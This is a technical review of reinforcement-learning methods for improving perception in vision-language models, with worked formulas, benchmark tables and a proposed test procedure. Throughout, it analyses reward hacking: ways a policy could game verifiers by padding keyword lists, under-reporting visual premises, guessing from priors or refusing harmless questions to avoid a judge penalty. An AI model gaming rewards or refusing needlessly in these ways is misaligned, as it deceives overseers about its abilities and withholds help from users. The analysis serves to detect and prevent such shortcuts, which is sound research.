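Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Perceval to check the claims in a model's reasoning, in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*. Perceval reads an image, a question and a response, and returns the exact strings in the response that contradict the image. To make its training data, they had Qwen2.5-VL answer questions that mostly required finding small objects, and had a stronger model, such as Gemini-2.5-Pro, mark the errors.

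During GRPO training, each token that Perceval flags gets a lower advantage:

$$A'_{i,t}=A_i-\alpha\,m_{i,t}\,|A_i|$$

Here $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for a flagged token and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty, which Min and colleagues set to 0.1. The values for the five banana rollouts would be:

| Response | Ordinary token | Flagged token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +0.82 | +0.74 |
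| Wrong answer | −1.22 | −1.34 |

A false claim in a correct response therefore still becomes more likely, with 90% of its usual advantage. Even at the maximum $\alpha$ of 1, its advantage would only drop to zero. When all the rollouts in a group have the same reward, $A_i$ is zero and so is the penalty, so Perceval can't correct a false claim on a question that the policy always answers correctly. This limit on the penalty is also a useful safeguard, because the verifier's mistakes can never outweigh the reward for the answer.

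| Benchmark | 3B, GRPO | 3B, with Perceval | 7B, GRPO | 7B, with Perceval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* (small objects) | 80.10 | 83.25 | 84.29 | 86.39 |
| BLINK | 49.13 | 48.75 | 53.55 | 54.49 |
| RealWorldQA | 62.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| MathVision | 23.36 | 26.32 | 27.96 | 30.92 |
| ChartQA | 83.32 | 86.48 | 85.16 | 84.44 |

Most scores rose, but the gains on V*, which has only 191 questions, come to six questions for the smaller model and four for the larger one. The MathVision gains are more surprising, because Perceval intervened only on perception data and training on the mathematics problems used ordinary GRPO. If these gains hold up in repeated runs, better perception carried over to problems where Perceval didn't check the claims.

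The choice of $\alpha$ casts some doubt on these numbers. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, V* accuracy fell to 78.53, below ordinary GRPO. Min and colleagues attribute this to Perceval flagging whole phrases, so that a strong penalty also applies to harmless words. But in a correct response, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.3 only lowers a flagged token's advantage from 0.74 to 0.57, so part of the drop may be ordinary variation between runs. They also compared values of $\alpha$ on benchmarks that appear in the main results, which favors the chosen value. In addition, they report two different ChartQA scores for the same 3B setting, 85.04 and 86.48.

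#### A hacking test scored by the verifier

Min and colleagues also tested for reward hacking by tracking the share of responses that Perceval flagged during training. The share fell at first and then leveled off. They conclude that the improvement was real, because they think a continued fall would have meant that the policy was learning to produce errors that Perceval would miss.

The curve can't support this conclusion, because Perceval counts only the errors it detects. The initial fall could reflect fewer errors or a shift toward errors that Perceval misses, and a plateau is compatible with both. Such a shift is plausible because the policy and the verifier are same-size versions of the same base model and may miss the same errors. To distinguish these explanations, people or an unrelated model would have to check a sample of the unflagged responses from early and late in training.

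### Checklists of visual facts

A policy that chooses its own claims can choose easy ones. One alternative is to make it state the facts on which its argument depends. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, ask the model to name, for each reasoning step, the visual fact that the step needs, such as "the radius is 2", or to declare that it needs none. A second model extracts lengths, angles and relations from the image once. A matching function then gives each item on the checklist a support score $p_j$ between 0 and 1, and the scores combine into a reliability:

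$$r=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ln(\epsilon+p_j)\Big)$$

where $M$ is the number of items and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. This is a geometric mean, so one bad premise counts heavily. With four fully supported items and one at 0.01, $r$ is about 0.40, while the ordinary average would be 0.80. A verifier called EVPV-PRM scores each step from −1 to 1, and a low $r$ shrinks the scores of the visual steps toward zero.

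Wang, Guan and colleagues use these scores to find faulty steps and to choose the best of eight solutions, but not to train the policy. On a benchmark of step errors, EVPV-PRM reached an F1 of 67.5, compared with 62.0 for an earlier verifier, VisualPRM. But the two were nearly level when choosing among solutions by an 8-billion-parameter model, at 41.7% and 41.4%.

Used as a training reward, the same formula would allow several shortcuts. The policy could label a step as needing no visual fact, and the gate would leave its score unchanged. Wang, Guan and colleagues acknowledge this kind of underreporting as a limitation. The policy could also add five obvious facts to the checklist above, which would raise $r$ from 0.40 to 0.63 without correcting the bad premise. And because the gate shrinks negative scores as well as positive ones, a false premise might raise a faulty step's score from −0.8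 to −0.16.

#### Questions with known answers

A policy can't leave hard items off a checklist that the trainer writes. PEARL, a method from 2025, builds such a checklist from separate questions about the image with known answers. Cho, Park and Park (2026) report in *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* that PEARL uses the results both to train perception and to guide the updates for reasoning. Yao and colleagues describe the checklist as a hard gate, in contrast to a reward that grows with the number of visual details, so a policy can't raise its reward by listing more objects. It could still use the image to pass the checklist and then answer the main question from its language prior, because the checklist answers and the main answer are separate responses.

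The checklist questions also need to be checked. Cho and colleagues found that existing checklists included questions that a model could answer from the text alone, that were irrelevant to the problem, or that required calculation. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to avoid such questions when it wrote new ones. A trainer could test whether the new questions depend on the image by running the checklist on gray images.

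#### Separate credit for the vision encoder

Cho and colleagues' method, Module-Specific Policy Optimization (MSPO), updates the vision encoder using only the checklist reward, and the projector and language model using only the final-answer reward. In ordinary GRPO with every part trainable, a reasoning error also penalizes the vision encoder, even if the encoder supplied everything the answer required.

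The encoder's reward is positive if the policy answers more than 70% of the checklist correctly and negative otherwise. Its size is $|2p^*-1|$, where $p^*$ is the probability that the policy's true accuracy exceeds 70%. MSPO calculates $p^*$ by updating a uniform prior over the true accuracy with the checklist answers, so the size of the reward depends on how much evidence the checklist provides.

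| Correct answers | Sign | $p^*$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | + | 0.66 | +0.31 |
| 5 of 5 | + | 0.88 | +0.76 |
| 4 of 5 | + | 0.58 | +0.16 |
| 3 of 5 | − | 0.26 | −0.49 |

A perfect result on two questions thus counts less than half as much as a perfect result on five. MSPO then compares the rewards within a group, as GRPO does, and scales them by $\sqrt{u(1-u)}$, where $u$ is the share of correct answers to the main problem. The encoder learns most from problems that the policy solves half the time and nothing from those it always or never solves.

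After training on Geometry3K, the 3B model averaged 37.2% over seven benchmarks with MSPO, compared with 35.2% with GRPO and 35.5% with PAPO. At 7B, the averages were 44.0% with MSPO, 42.0% with GRPO and 41.1% with PAPO. MSPO used extra questions and rollouts, but these alone can't explain the gain. The gain also depended on which weights the rewards updated. When Cho and colleagues applied both rewards to the whole 3B network, the average fell to 34.0%, below ordinary GRPO.

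The evidence for better perception is more modest. On held-out problems, the MSPO model gave 7,084 correct checklist answers, 175 (2.5%) more than the PAPO model, but only the MSPO model had been trained on this kind of question. The encoder may also supply better visual tokens, but MSPO still trains the language model with the ordinary answer reward, which adds no new incentive to use them.

#### Descriptions that have to suffice

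Another test, which needs no list of facts, checks whether a reasoner that sees only the policy's description of the image can answer the question. If it can, the description contained the necessary information. Cho and colleagues report that MoCA, a method from 2026, uses a text-only reasoner in this way to separate perception errors from reasoning errors. Vision-SR1 has the policy answer again from its own description, so it needs no outside verifier.

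This reward favors relevant details over long lists, but a description can be sufficient without being true. A reasoner that expects bananas to be yellow can answer a question about the fruit's color from "a piece of fruit, probably a banana." The description could also state the answer, whether or not the policy got it from the image. A trainer can detect reliance on the reasoner's prior by also giving it an empty description, and counting a description as useful only if it raises the success rate above that baseline.

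### An experiment on reward hacking

Yao and colleagues tested directly what happens when a reward for visual evidence relies on a poor verifier. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, mainly on questions about images that the model should either answer or refuse because they are risky. They used three rewards:

- R1 (outcome-only) looks at whether the response answers or refuses. On ambiguous questions, it pays 2.0 for refusing and 0.5 for answering.
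- R2 (answer-aware) removes that preference for refusing and adds points for words that also occur in a reference answer.
- R3 (evidence-aware) adds a check of visual evidence to R2.

The reward hacking rate is the share of the trained models' responses that a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, classified as hacking. Examples of hacking include refusing a harmless question and giving a generic answer.

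| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, outcome-only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| R2, answer-aware | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| R3, keyword evidence | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Using a larger model helped but did not compensate for a bad reward. The judge rated 54.9% of the 32B model's responses worse than the same model's responses before reinforcement learning when it was trained with R1, and 26.4% when it was trained with R2. Adding ambiguous questions to training and testing raised the 2B model's hacking rate with R1 from 42.6% to 48.1%.

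Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning created new failures, because hacking was more common among responses whose reward had risen than among all responses. That comparison shows that the reward favored hacking, but not that the failures were new, since it does not account for whether the earlier response to the same question was also hacking. The direct ratings are better evidence. On average, the 2B model trained with R1 scored 0.98 points lower than its predecessor on a ten-point scale.

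#### The choice of algorithm

In a separate stress test, one exact refusal sentence earned a reward of 5, and any other response earned at most 1. The hacking rate was 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others in its group. With DAPO, the rate was 67.2% for the 2B model and 45.5% for the 8B model.

Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO dilutes extreme rewards. Suppose one rollout in eight produces the sentence and gets a reward of 5, while the others get −1. RLOO gives that rollout an advantage of $5-(-1)=6$, while GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, gives it 2.6. The smaller advantage slows the policy's discovery of the shortcut, but about half of the GRPO models' responses still counted as hacking.

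#### Keywords as visual evidence

R3 uses a list of things visible in each training image, 19 on average, which a vision-language model extracted in advance. It adds $0.5e-0.8h$ to the reward, where

$$e=1.5\sqrt{\frac{\text{listed items mentioned}}{\text{items on the list}}},\qquad h=2\cdot\frac{\text{unsupported words}}{\text{content words}}$$

A word is unsupported if it appears neither on the list nor in the reference answer. Together the two terms roughly cover recall and precision, but a policy can increase its reward by adding words from the list, without correcting or removing any false statements. Suppose the list has 16 one-word items and a response has 20 different content words, of which 4 are on the list, 6 are in the reference answer and 10 are unsupported. Then $e=0.75$, $h=1$, and the evidence terms contribute −0.43. If the policy appends the other 12 items, $e$ rises to 1.5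 and $h$ falls to 0.63, because the same 10 unsupported words are now a smaller share of the response. The contribution becomes +0.25, so after a length penalty of 0.12 the policy has gained about 0.56.

The policy may need to use the image to recite the items, but it doesn't have to use that information to answer the question. Word matching also can't distinguish "the knife is on the table" from "the knife is under the table".

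The hacking rate was 2.2 to 3.4 points higher with R3 than with R2 at all four model sizes. Each difference is only 7 to 11 responses on a test set of 320, so none would be convincing alone, but their agreement across sizes makes a real effect more likely. The gap for the 2B model was wider on ambiguous questions, at 36.7% with R3 and 30.6% with R2.

#### A model as the judge

Yao and colleagues then replaced the keyword check with a vision-language model that read the image and the response and rated its claims as grounded (+2), partially grounded (+0.5) or not grounded (−2). The hacking rate was 8.5%, down from 10.0% with R2. They conclude that evidence rewards help only when the verifier is reliable, and advise against adding visual evidence that only keywords can check.

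The comparison is weaker than they present it. They write that they changed only the verifier, but they used the keyword check on safety questions and the model judge on questions about charts. Charts contain printed values that a judge can compare with the response, and the hacking rate on the chart questions was already low. They also used the same model, Qwen3-VL-235B, as both the training judge and the evaluator, so the policy may have learned what that model accepts. To isolate the effect of the verifier, they would have to run both verifiers on the same questions and use an unrelated evaluator.

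A model can also avoid the judge's −2 penalty for an ungrounded answer by refusing to answer, since refusals skip the judge and receive zero. The other parts of the reward therefore have to discourage needless refusals.

Wang, Guan and colleagues provide some independent support for the broader conclusion. They deliberately corrupted the extracted facts and measured the effect on EVPV-PRM. Its F1 was 67.5 with the original facts, 62.1 with none, and 59.8 when they shuffled the facts so that the right values belonged to the wrong parts of the diagram. In that test, wrong facts lowered the score more than missing facts did, even though the verifier still had access to the image.

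## Testing whether the trained model sees better

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers working on visual question answering designed several objectives to discourage models from answering without using the image, and reported large gains on a benchmark meant to penalize guessing. Other researchers then got the same gains from training signals that contained no useful information about the image. The newer objectives need similar checks, because a higher score can come from better perception, better reasoning or a new way of guessing.

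### Early objectives against blind answers

The models of that period were small networks that picked each answer from a fixed list. The benchmark was VQA-CP (CP stands for "changing priors"), an existing data set re-sorted so that common answers in training became rare in the test. In one version, "tennis" is the most common answer to "What sport is ...?" in training and "skiing" is rare, while the test reverses this.

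Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, trained the model against an adversary, a second network that tries to answer from the model's encoding of the question alone. The objective is

$$\min_{f,g,h}\ \max_{f_Q}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{VQA}}(f,g,h)-\lambda_Q\,\mathcal{L}_{Q}(f_Q,g)$$

where $g$ encodes the question, $h$ encodes the image, $f$ combines them into an answer and $f_Q$ is the adversary. The adversary lowers its own loss, $\mathcal{L}_Q$, while the question encoder changes so as to raise it. If the encoding no longer reveals the likely answer, the model has to get it from the image.

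They added a term that rewards a large gap between the adversary's entropy and the model's entropy when given the image. Like PAPO's divergence, this gap does not depend on which answer is correct. The term updates only the question encoder, because the other parts of the model could widen the gap just by becoming overconfident.

With both terms, accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 24.96% to 33.29% for an older model and from 39.74% to 41.17% for a stronger one, UpDn. But UpDn's accuracy rose from 42.27% to 65.49% on yes-or-no questions and fell from 46.05% to 35.48% on questions that are neither yes-or-no nor numeric. Guessing without looking at the image rarely works on those open questions, so better perception should have raised accuracy there too.

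Other researchers trained models to rely on the image regions that people use. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used maps of the regions that people had to uncover in a blurred image before they could answer a question. These maps cover about 6% of the training data. HINT uses gradients to measure how strongly each region affects the correct answer's score, and penalizes the model for every pair of regions that it ranks in the opposite order from people. It reached 46.73% on VQA-CP, compared with 41.17% for the adversary. A related method, Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR), penalizes the model when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does, or when the region that most influences the correct answer supports a wrong answer even more.

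### The same gains from irrelevant regions

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) retrained HINT and SCR with the wrong image regions. UpDn without either method scored 40.1% on VQA-CP. Each result below is an average of five runs.

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as important by people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Marked as unimportant by people | 48.0 | 49.2 |
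| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn every epoch | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Training on the human maps made the models rely on a relevant region more often than the other variants did, but they still did so in only 30% of correct answers for HINT and 20% for SCR. This difference did not affect accuracy.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to forgetting. HINT lowered accuracy on the training set from 84.0% to 73.9%, and a model that has partly unlearned the training answers does better on a test where those answers are reversed. HINT also lowered accuracy on VQA v2, where the common answers are the same in training and testing, from 64.4% to 61.3%.

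To test this explanation, they replaced the visual signal with a loss that pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, toward zero. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data gave 48.9%. The model cannot learn anything about images from this loss. Suppose "yellow" is correct for a share $\pi$ of the questions with a certain wording. If the extra loss is applied at full weight to all the data, the best score for "yellow" given only the wording falls from $\pi$ to $\pi/2$. Every answer's score is halved and their order stays the same, so even the gain from forgetting must depend on how training proceeds and when it stops.

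### Guessing the opposite of the usual answer

A program can do well on part of VQA-CP without the image. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues (2020) counted how often each answer was paired with each opening phrase of the training questions, then sampled answers in inverse proportion to these counts.

Suppose "no" is correct for 90% of the training questions with a certain opening, but for 10% of the test questions with that opening. The program weights "no" by $1/0.9$ and "yes" by $1/0.1$, so it answers "yes" 90% of the time and is right on $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=82\%$ of these test questions. On the real yes-or-no questions it scored 83.25%, more than any published method in the comparison.

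| Method | Yes-or-no, test | Open questions, test | All, test | All, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 42.98 | 43.95 | 38.82 | 64.73 |
| Inverted guessing | 83.25 | 0.02 | 31.81 | 24.35 |
| UpDn with its top answer removed | 82.44 | 22.26 | 40.61 | 30.90 |
| UpDn with random-image penalty, weight 5 | 75.06 | 45.99 | 51.15 | 59.28 |
| UpDn with random-image penalty, weight 12 | 83.89 | 44.20 | 55.37 | 54.24 |

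The last column gives accuracy on held-out questions with the same common answers as the training set. The random-image penalty pairs each question with another question's image and lowers the probability of the correct answer, much as PAPO can lower the probability of the response when the image is masked. At weight 12, the penalty gave the best overall test score but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by more than 10 points. At weight 5, accuracy on open questions rose by 2 points in the test and fell by 2.3 on ordinary data, which Teney and colleagues consider a possible sign of real generalization.

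Common practice had concealed this trade-off. Researchers usually retrained the model on VQA v2 before measuring ordinary accuracy, and that dataset's more balanced answers make inversion less harmful. With retraining, the penalty at weight 12 seemed to lower ordinary accuracy by only 2.7 points. Many researchers had also chosen their settings using the test set. Teney and colleagues recommend evaluating the same trained model on both kinds of data and focusing on open questions.

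A benchmark of only recolored objects would have the same weakness, so the test also has to include images of the objects in their usual colors, as a counterfactual pair does.

### Separating perception from reasoning

Even a real gain does not show which skill improved. *Perception or Reasoning?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Perception and Reasoning Attribution (PARA), which gives a model one kind of help at a time on the questions it answers incorrectly.

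In the perception test, a stronger model describes the image in detail without seeing the question, and the original model then tries the question again with this description. In the reasoning test, the original model writes the description and the stronger model answers from it. Yang and colleagues count a success in the reasoning test only if the stronger model can also answer from the image itself. They used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna as the stronger models and combined the results from both.

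If $F$ is the set of failures, $P$ the failures corrected by a better description and $R$ those corrected by a better reasoner, then

$$\text{perceptual headroom}=\frac{|P|}{|F|},\qquad \text{reasoning headroom}=\frac{|R|}{|F|}$$

In one example, Qwen3-VL-4B has to read real GDP from the point where two curves cross in an economics graph. It places the crossing at 500, where the graph has an unrelated vertical line. When it is given a description that lists the points on each curve, it finds the correct value, 400. This failure belongs to $P$. A question can belong to both sets, so the two kinds of headroom may add up to more than 1.

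The results varied by model and benchmark. On MathVista, which many researchers treat as a test of reasoning, all four models had more perceptual headroom than reasoning headroom. On MME, a broad test of visual abilities, Qwen3-VL-4B had less perceptual headroom (0.38) than reasoning headroom (0.47), while Gemma-3-27B had more (0.79 against 0.51).

#### Smaller gains where perception is the bottleneck

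Yang and colleagues compared each benchmark's headroom before training with its relative gain from reinforcement learning. The gains were smaller on benchmarks with more perceptual headroom and larger on those where the stronger reasoner could correct more of the recoverable failures. Both trends held for both algorithms and both model sizes.

PARA's measure of perception is probably too generous. The model gets at least one new attempt for each of the two descriptions, and a single success is enough. On a question with four options, two independent random guesses include the right answer 44% of the time. For Qwen3-VL-2B, perceptual headroom averages 0.51 on the nine multiple-choice benchmarks and 0.41 on the other eight, and lucky guesses would produce a gap in this direction. Repeating the test with a description of an unrelated image would show how many failures disappear by chance.

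The reasoning test needs a similar control, because a strong model may answer from the question alone. Yang and colleagues found that models answered almost as accurately from their own descriptions as from the image, losing 0.1 to 3.4 points on average. The loss would also be small if the questions could be answered without the image.

The samples are also small. PARA used 200 questions per benchmark, so a model with 92% accuracy on ScienceQA has only about 16 failures to analyze. The link between headroom and training gains is therefore a useful lead, but it does not establish that reinforcement learning fails to improve perception.

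#### Turning up the visual signal

Yang and colleagues then trained with Vision-SR1, which rewards image descriptions that are sufficient to answer the question without the image, and VPPO, which concentrates updates on tokens that depend on the image. They increased the weight of Vision-SR1's perception reward and reduced the share of tokens that VPPO uses for updates. Neither change reliably produced larger gains on the benchmarks where better perception could raise scores more.

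Their explanation is that both methods influence attention only indirectly. The reward changes the output probabilities, and the resulting gradient has to pass back through the network before it reaches the weights that determine which parts of the image the model attends to. The gradient does take this indirect path, but it can still be useful. With Vision-SR1, the 4B model scored 29.1 on PerceptionBench, a test of fine visual detail, compared with 25.7 for GRPO. A perception reward can therefore help even if doubling it does not double the improvement.

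### Training attention directly

Attention distillation trains the model to copy a pattern of attention. One such method, On-Policy Attention Distillation (OPAD), keeps attention close to its earlier pattern for successful rollouts and pushes it away for unsuccessful ones. If the model attends to the right place but then miscalculates, OPAD would train it to attend elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues propose Group-Relative Attention Distillation (GRAD) to avoid this. From each GRPO group, it selects the rollout with the highest reward, or the shortest of them if several tie. Every rollout with a negative advantage then learns to distribute its attention over the image as the selected one did. The added loss for rollout $i$ is

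$$\max(-A_i,0)\;D_{\text{JS}}(p_i\,\|\,p_{\text{best}})$$

where $p_i$ and $p_{\text{best}}$ are the two attention distributions over the visual tokens. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. It can't exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so GRAD does not share the unlimited incentive that made PAPO collapse.

Suppose the best rollout gives 70% of its image attention to the banana's peel, 10% to the stem and 20% to the background, while a failed rollout gives 20%, 60% and 20%. The divergence between the two distributions is 0.17. With an advantage of −1.22, the failed rollout adds 0.21 to the loss. The loss falls as that rollout's attention moves from the stem to the peel.

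| Training | 2B, average | 2B, PerceptionBench | 4B, average | 4B, PerceptionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.0 | 22.7 | 54.6 | 24.8 |
| GRPO | 46.5 | 21.3 | 57.0 | 25.7 |
| Vision-SR1 | 47.9 | 23.7 | 58.2 | 29.1 |
| VPPO | 47.3 | 22.8 | 57.5 | 25.9 |
| OPAD | 46.1 | 20.3 | 57.3 | 25.1 |
| GRAD | 49.4 | 24.4 | 59.5 | 27.9 |

The averages cover seven benchmarks, with one training run per method. GRAD has the best average at both model sizes, although Vision-SR1 does better on PerceptionBench at 4B. Raising the weight on OPAD's attention loss made its gains depend less on perceptual headroom, but OPAD still scored below GRPO on PerceptionBench at both sizes. Weaker dependence on headroom is therefore not enough to show that a model sees better, since it can also mean that the method helps less with reasoning.

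Yang and colleagues ran a control like the one that revealed the problem with HINT. When they took the attention pattern from a randomly chosen rollout, the 2B model's average score fell to 45.5, below GRPO's. The choice of target therefore seems to matter, but the size of its effect is unclear because this variant apparently also dropped the restriction to visual tokens, a change that had already lowered the average to 47.9 in an intermediate run. That intermediate run has the same scores on five of seven benchmarks as a different run with a weaker attention loss. Separate training runs are unlikely to match so closely, so one of the two sets of scores may be a copying error.

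They also report that GRAD reduced perceptual headroom on five benchmarks and GRPO on two. But headroom is a share of the remaining failures, so it can change even if perception does not. If better descriptions would correct 40 of 100 failures, and training then removes 20 pure reasoning errors, perceptual headroom rises from 0.40 to 0.50. A trainer should therefore compare the number of questions that better descriptions would correct, as well as the share.

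#### Whether a policy can game attention

A model can meet an attention target without using what it attends to. Selvaraju and colleagues tried supervising attention directly before they settled on gradients. Earlier work had shown that this makes attention more human-like, but they found that it did not reduce language bias, because the later layers could still ignore the image.

GRAD allows this. It rescales the attention on the image to add up to 1 before comparing rollouts, so a policy that puts 0.1% of its total attention on the image can match the target as well as one that puts 50% there. The selected rollout may also not have used the image. In the five-rollout banana example, three correct answers tie, and the shortest is likely to be a bare guess of "yellow". GRAD would then push the attention of the rollout that examined the stem toward that of one that did not use the photograph.

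Another doubt is that GRAD supervises only the last layer. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) blocked attention to the image in different parts of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-VL-32B. When the model answered a counting question directly, blocking the question's access to the image from about layer 44 upward caused no observed drop in performance. If smaller models behave similarly, training could change where the last layer attends with little effect on the answer. GRAD's gains would then have to come from changes that its training loss causes in earlier layers.

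A trainer can test whether the model sees better by altering the image region that receives the most attention and checking whether the answer changes as it should, rather than relying on attention maps alone.

### When dependence should fall

Grounded models do not need the image equally at every step. Osaka and colleagues asked the 32B model two questions about scenes of colored shapes. For example, they asked which quadrant contained the only red triangle, then how many blue objects were in that quadrant. The correct answer to the first question, "lower right", does not include the colors that the model needs to answer the second.

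One experiment cut the model's attention to the image at different points as it reasoned through the second question, while keeping everything it had already computed. Accuracy fell by 16.7 percentage points when the cut came just before the model wrote down the first of the colors it needed, but didn't change when the cut came after the model had written enough to determine the count.

They confirmed this by replacing the model's stored image information with that from a recolored scene. The model's answers shifted toward the count in the new scene when the replacement was made before it had written the colors, but not when it was made afterward. Recoloring an object in another quadrant lowered the score by about 1 point, within the margin of error, so the replacement itself did not cause the shift.

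Supplying the colors in the prompt also removed the dependence, but describing the same objects without colors did not. Visible text explains only part of this, because the model's internal states had evidently also stored some visual information that the text did not contain. When Osaka and colleagues replayed an identical 64-token opening, cutting off the image lowered the score by 6 points if the model had been able to use the image while processing the question, and by 14 points if it had not.

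The comparison before and after writing covers one model and one synthetic task. It doesn't prove that writing the colors caused the change, because the model may have already reached an answer by then. But it is enough to show why an objective should not require every token to depend equally on the image. In the response "The peel is green, so the banana is unripe," the word "green" should depend on the photograph. "Unripe" then follows from the text, so its probability should be about the same when the trainer masks the image. PAPO still rewards a difference at "unripe". The policy could gain that reward by relying less on its earlier text when the image is masked, or by leaving out the color, so that the reader has to guess why the banana is unripe. VPPO and PGPO suit this pattern better because they direct the update to the words that depend most on the image.

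The result also means that a test has to remove or change the image from the start, before the model processes the question. If a tester removes it halfway through a response, a model that has made good use of it may still perform as well as before.

### Too much trust in the image

Training against the language prior can also make a model neglect useful text. In *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (Grand and Belinkov, 2019), training with a question-only adversary on one version of VQA-CP raised test accuracy from 37.87% to 45.69% but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 65.79% to 46.94%. Accuracy on test questions that begin "What color is the" dropped from 47.71% to 21.36%.

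Grand and Belinkov then sorted a random sample of errors by hand. In one, the model answered "beach" when asked which animal was in the picture. In another, it failed to use the fact that mustard is yellow. It also focused on a bright orange parrot instead of the part of the image the question was about. They conclude that the adversary may encourage the model to rely on visual features at the expense of the question.

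This evidence is qualitative and comes from small models trained with an adversary that removes information from the question. The objectives used with GRPO leave the question intact, so they may not have the same effect. They could still make a model trust the image too much, since PAPO's divergence rewards the image's influence on an answer even when the text is the better source. Wang and colleagues' test with images of random noise was too easy to rule this out.

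A better test gives the model text and an image that lead to different answers. Suppose a problem asks for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, but the attached diagram labels the legs 5 and 12. The prompt specifies that the written values are correct. The hypotenuse is 5 according to the text and 13 according to the diagram. If the trained model answers 13 more often than the starting model did, training has increased its reliance on images beyond what the task justifies.

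### A test procedure

The tests below detect different shortcuts, so passing one does not make up for failing another. Each result needs to be compared with both the starting model and a model trained the same way but without the added visual objective.

| Test | Shortcut it exposes | Result that signals trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image before the question | Guessing from the wording | Most of the above-chance accuracy remains |
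| Swap the image for one with a different correct answer | Repeating the usual answer, or always choosing an unusual one | Pair accuracy does not rise, even if the answers change more often |
| Hide a region that does not matter | Reacting to the mask | Answers change more often than the starting model's |
| Add noise that leaves the answer visible | Treating any damage as missing evidence | Accuracy falls more than the starting model's |
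| Train on gray images | Learning answer formats and text habits | Much of the gain on real test images remains |
| Train with a random version of the added signal | Benefiting from side effects of the extra loss | The gain is about the same |
| Give a misleading image with correct text | Trusting the image over a better source | More answers follow the image |
| Run text-only tasks | Giving up language skills for visual ones | Accuracy falls |

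The random signal should resemble the real one in everything except its content. For a claim reward, the trainer can shuffle the verifier's scores among the rollouts in a group. For VPPO, the control is a random 40% of the tokens, and for GRAD it is an attention pattern from an unrelated image. PAPO's divergence is harder to randomize, but a run with only PAPO's entropy penalties would show how much they contribute.

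Hidden regions should have the same area whether or not they matter to the question. Otherwise, the model's output may change more when the important region is hidden only because the black patch is larger.

Detecting a small change in accuracy takes many questions. If $k$ of $n$ answers switch between right and wrong from one model to the other, the standard error of the change is roughly $\sqrt{k}/n$. In the long geometry run from Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 137 of 601 answers switched, so the standard error is 1.9 percentage points. A change of less than about 4 points would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance on that benchmark. This calculation leaves out variation between training runs, so the two controls that require retraining and the model they are meant to test each need several random seeds.
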